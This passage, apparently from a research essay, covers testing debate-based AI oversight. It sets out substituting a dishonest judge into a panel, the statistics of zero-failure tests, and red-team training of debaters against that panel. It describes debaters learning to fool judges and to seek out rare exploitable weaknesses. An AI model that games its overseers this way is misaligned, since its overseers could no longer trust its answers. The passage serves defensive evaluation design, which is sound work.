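Measuring only accuracy can also miss a dishonest judge's effect on training. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures how much more reward a debater gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Applying this measure to a panel with a substitute would show whether one dishonest judge makes lying more rewarding for debaters, even if most verdicts stay the same.

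They acknowledge that their method depends on current models being able to imitate truthful and deceptive behaviour when told to. A scripted substitute is similarly limited because it is cruder than a judge who chooses when to lie or argues with the other judges. If the substitute changes many verdicts, the protocol has a problem, but even if it changes few, a cleverer judge might change more. When replacing the copies of one model corrupts at least half the panel, a better way of combining the votes, such as the geometric median, won't help.

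### What 300 debates can show

Suppose replacing Erin changes no verdict in 300 independent debates. If the true rate of changed verdicts were r, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when r is 0.99%, so the test supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect:

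upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 debates. At a rate of 1%, a million training debates would still include 10,000 changed verdicts.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars gives an interval of zero width when a test records no failures, as if the true failure rate were certain to be zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 failures out of 300 extends up to 1.3%.

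The debates also have to be independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions made the margin of error three times as wide on one reading test. If the 300 debates consist of ten about each of 30 articles, and debates about the same article always turn out alike, the designer has only 30 independent results and the upper limit is 9.5%. Replacing each of seven judges in the same 300 debates produces 2,100 results, but they still come from only 300 debates.

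On a panel of seven independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, one partisan should change about 12 verdicts in 300. If the designer finds no changed verdicts, the questions may be too easy, or the judges may share mistakes that a debater could exploit.

### Debaters who look for weak cases

The 1% limit applies to debates drawn at random from the same source as the test, which training debates are not, because debaters repeat whatever wins. Suppose the panel has an exploitable weakness in 0.5% of debates. A test of 300 debates will miss it 22% of the time, but a debater that practises on 100,000 debates will encounter it about 500 times and can learn to trigger it.

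Test results can also go out of date, because debaters may learn to fool a judge during training, as Alice did in the Google DeepMind experiments. A steady win rate doesn't rule this out, because two debaters can win equally often throughout training while both change their strategies, as Kenton and colleagues note. A designer should therefore repeat the substitution test on debaters from several stages of training.

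*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate could keep an AI system's errors to a small fraction of cases, but that this makes the system safe only where the stakes are low enough to tolerate that error rate. For riskier uses, the designer has to look for rare failures, which ordinary testing is poor at finding. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

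*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial remedy. It estimates how likely each query is to produce a bad response, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across up to 1,000 times as many queries. A designer could apply this to debates by running the panel many times on each one and measuring how often the substitute changes the verdict. A few debates with unusually high rates would suggest that worse ones exist. The forecast assumes that future debates come from the same source as the tested ones, an assumption that trained debaters would violate.

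A more direct test is to train debaters against a panel that includes the dishonest judge, and reward them for winning with false answers. Any wins reveal weaknesses that the designer can fix. If the debaters find none, the designer can't infer a 1% limit from that, because the debates weren't a random sample. The result shows only that debaters of that ability, with that much training, failed to find a weakness.
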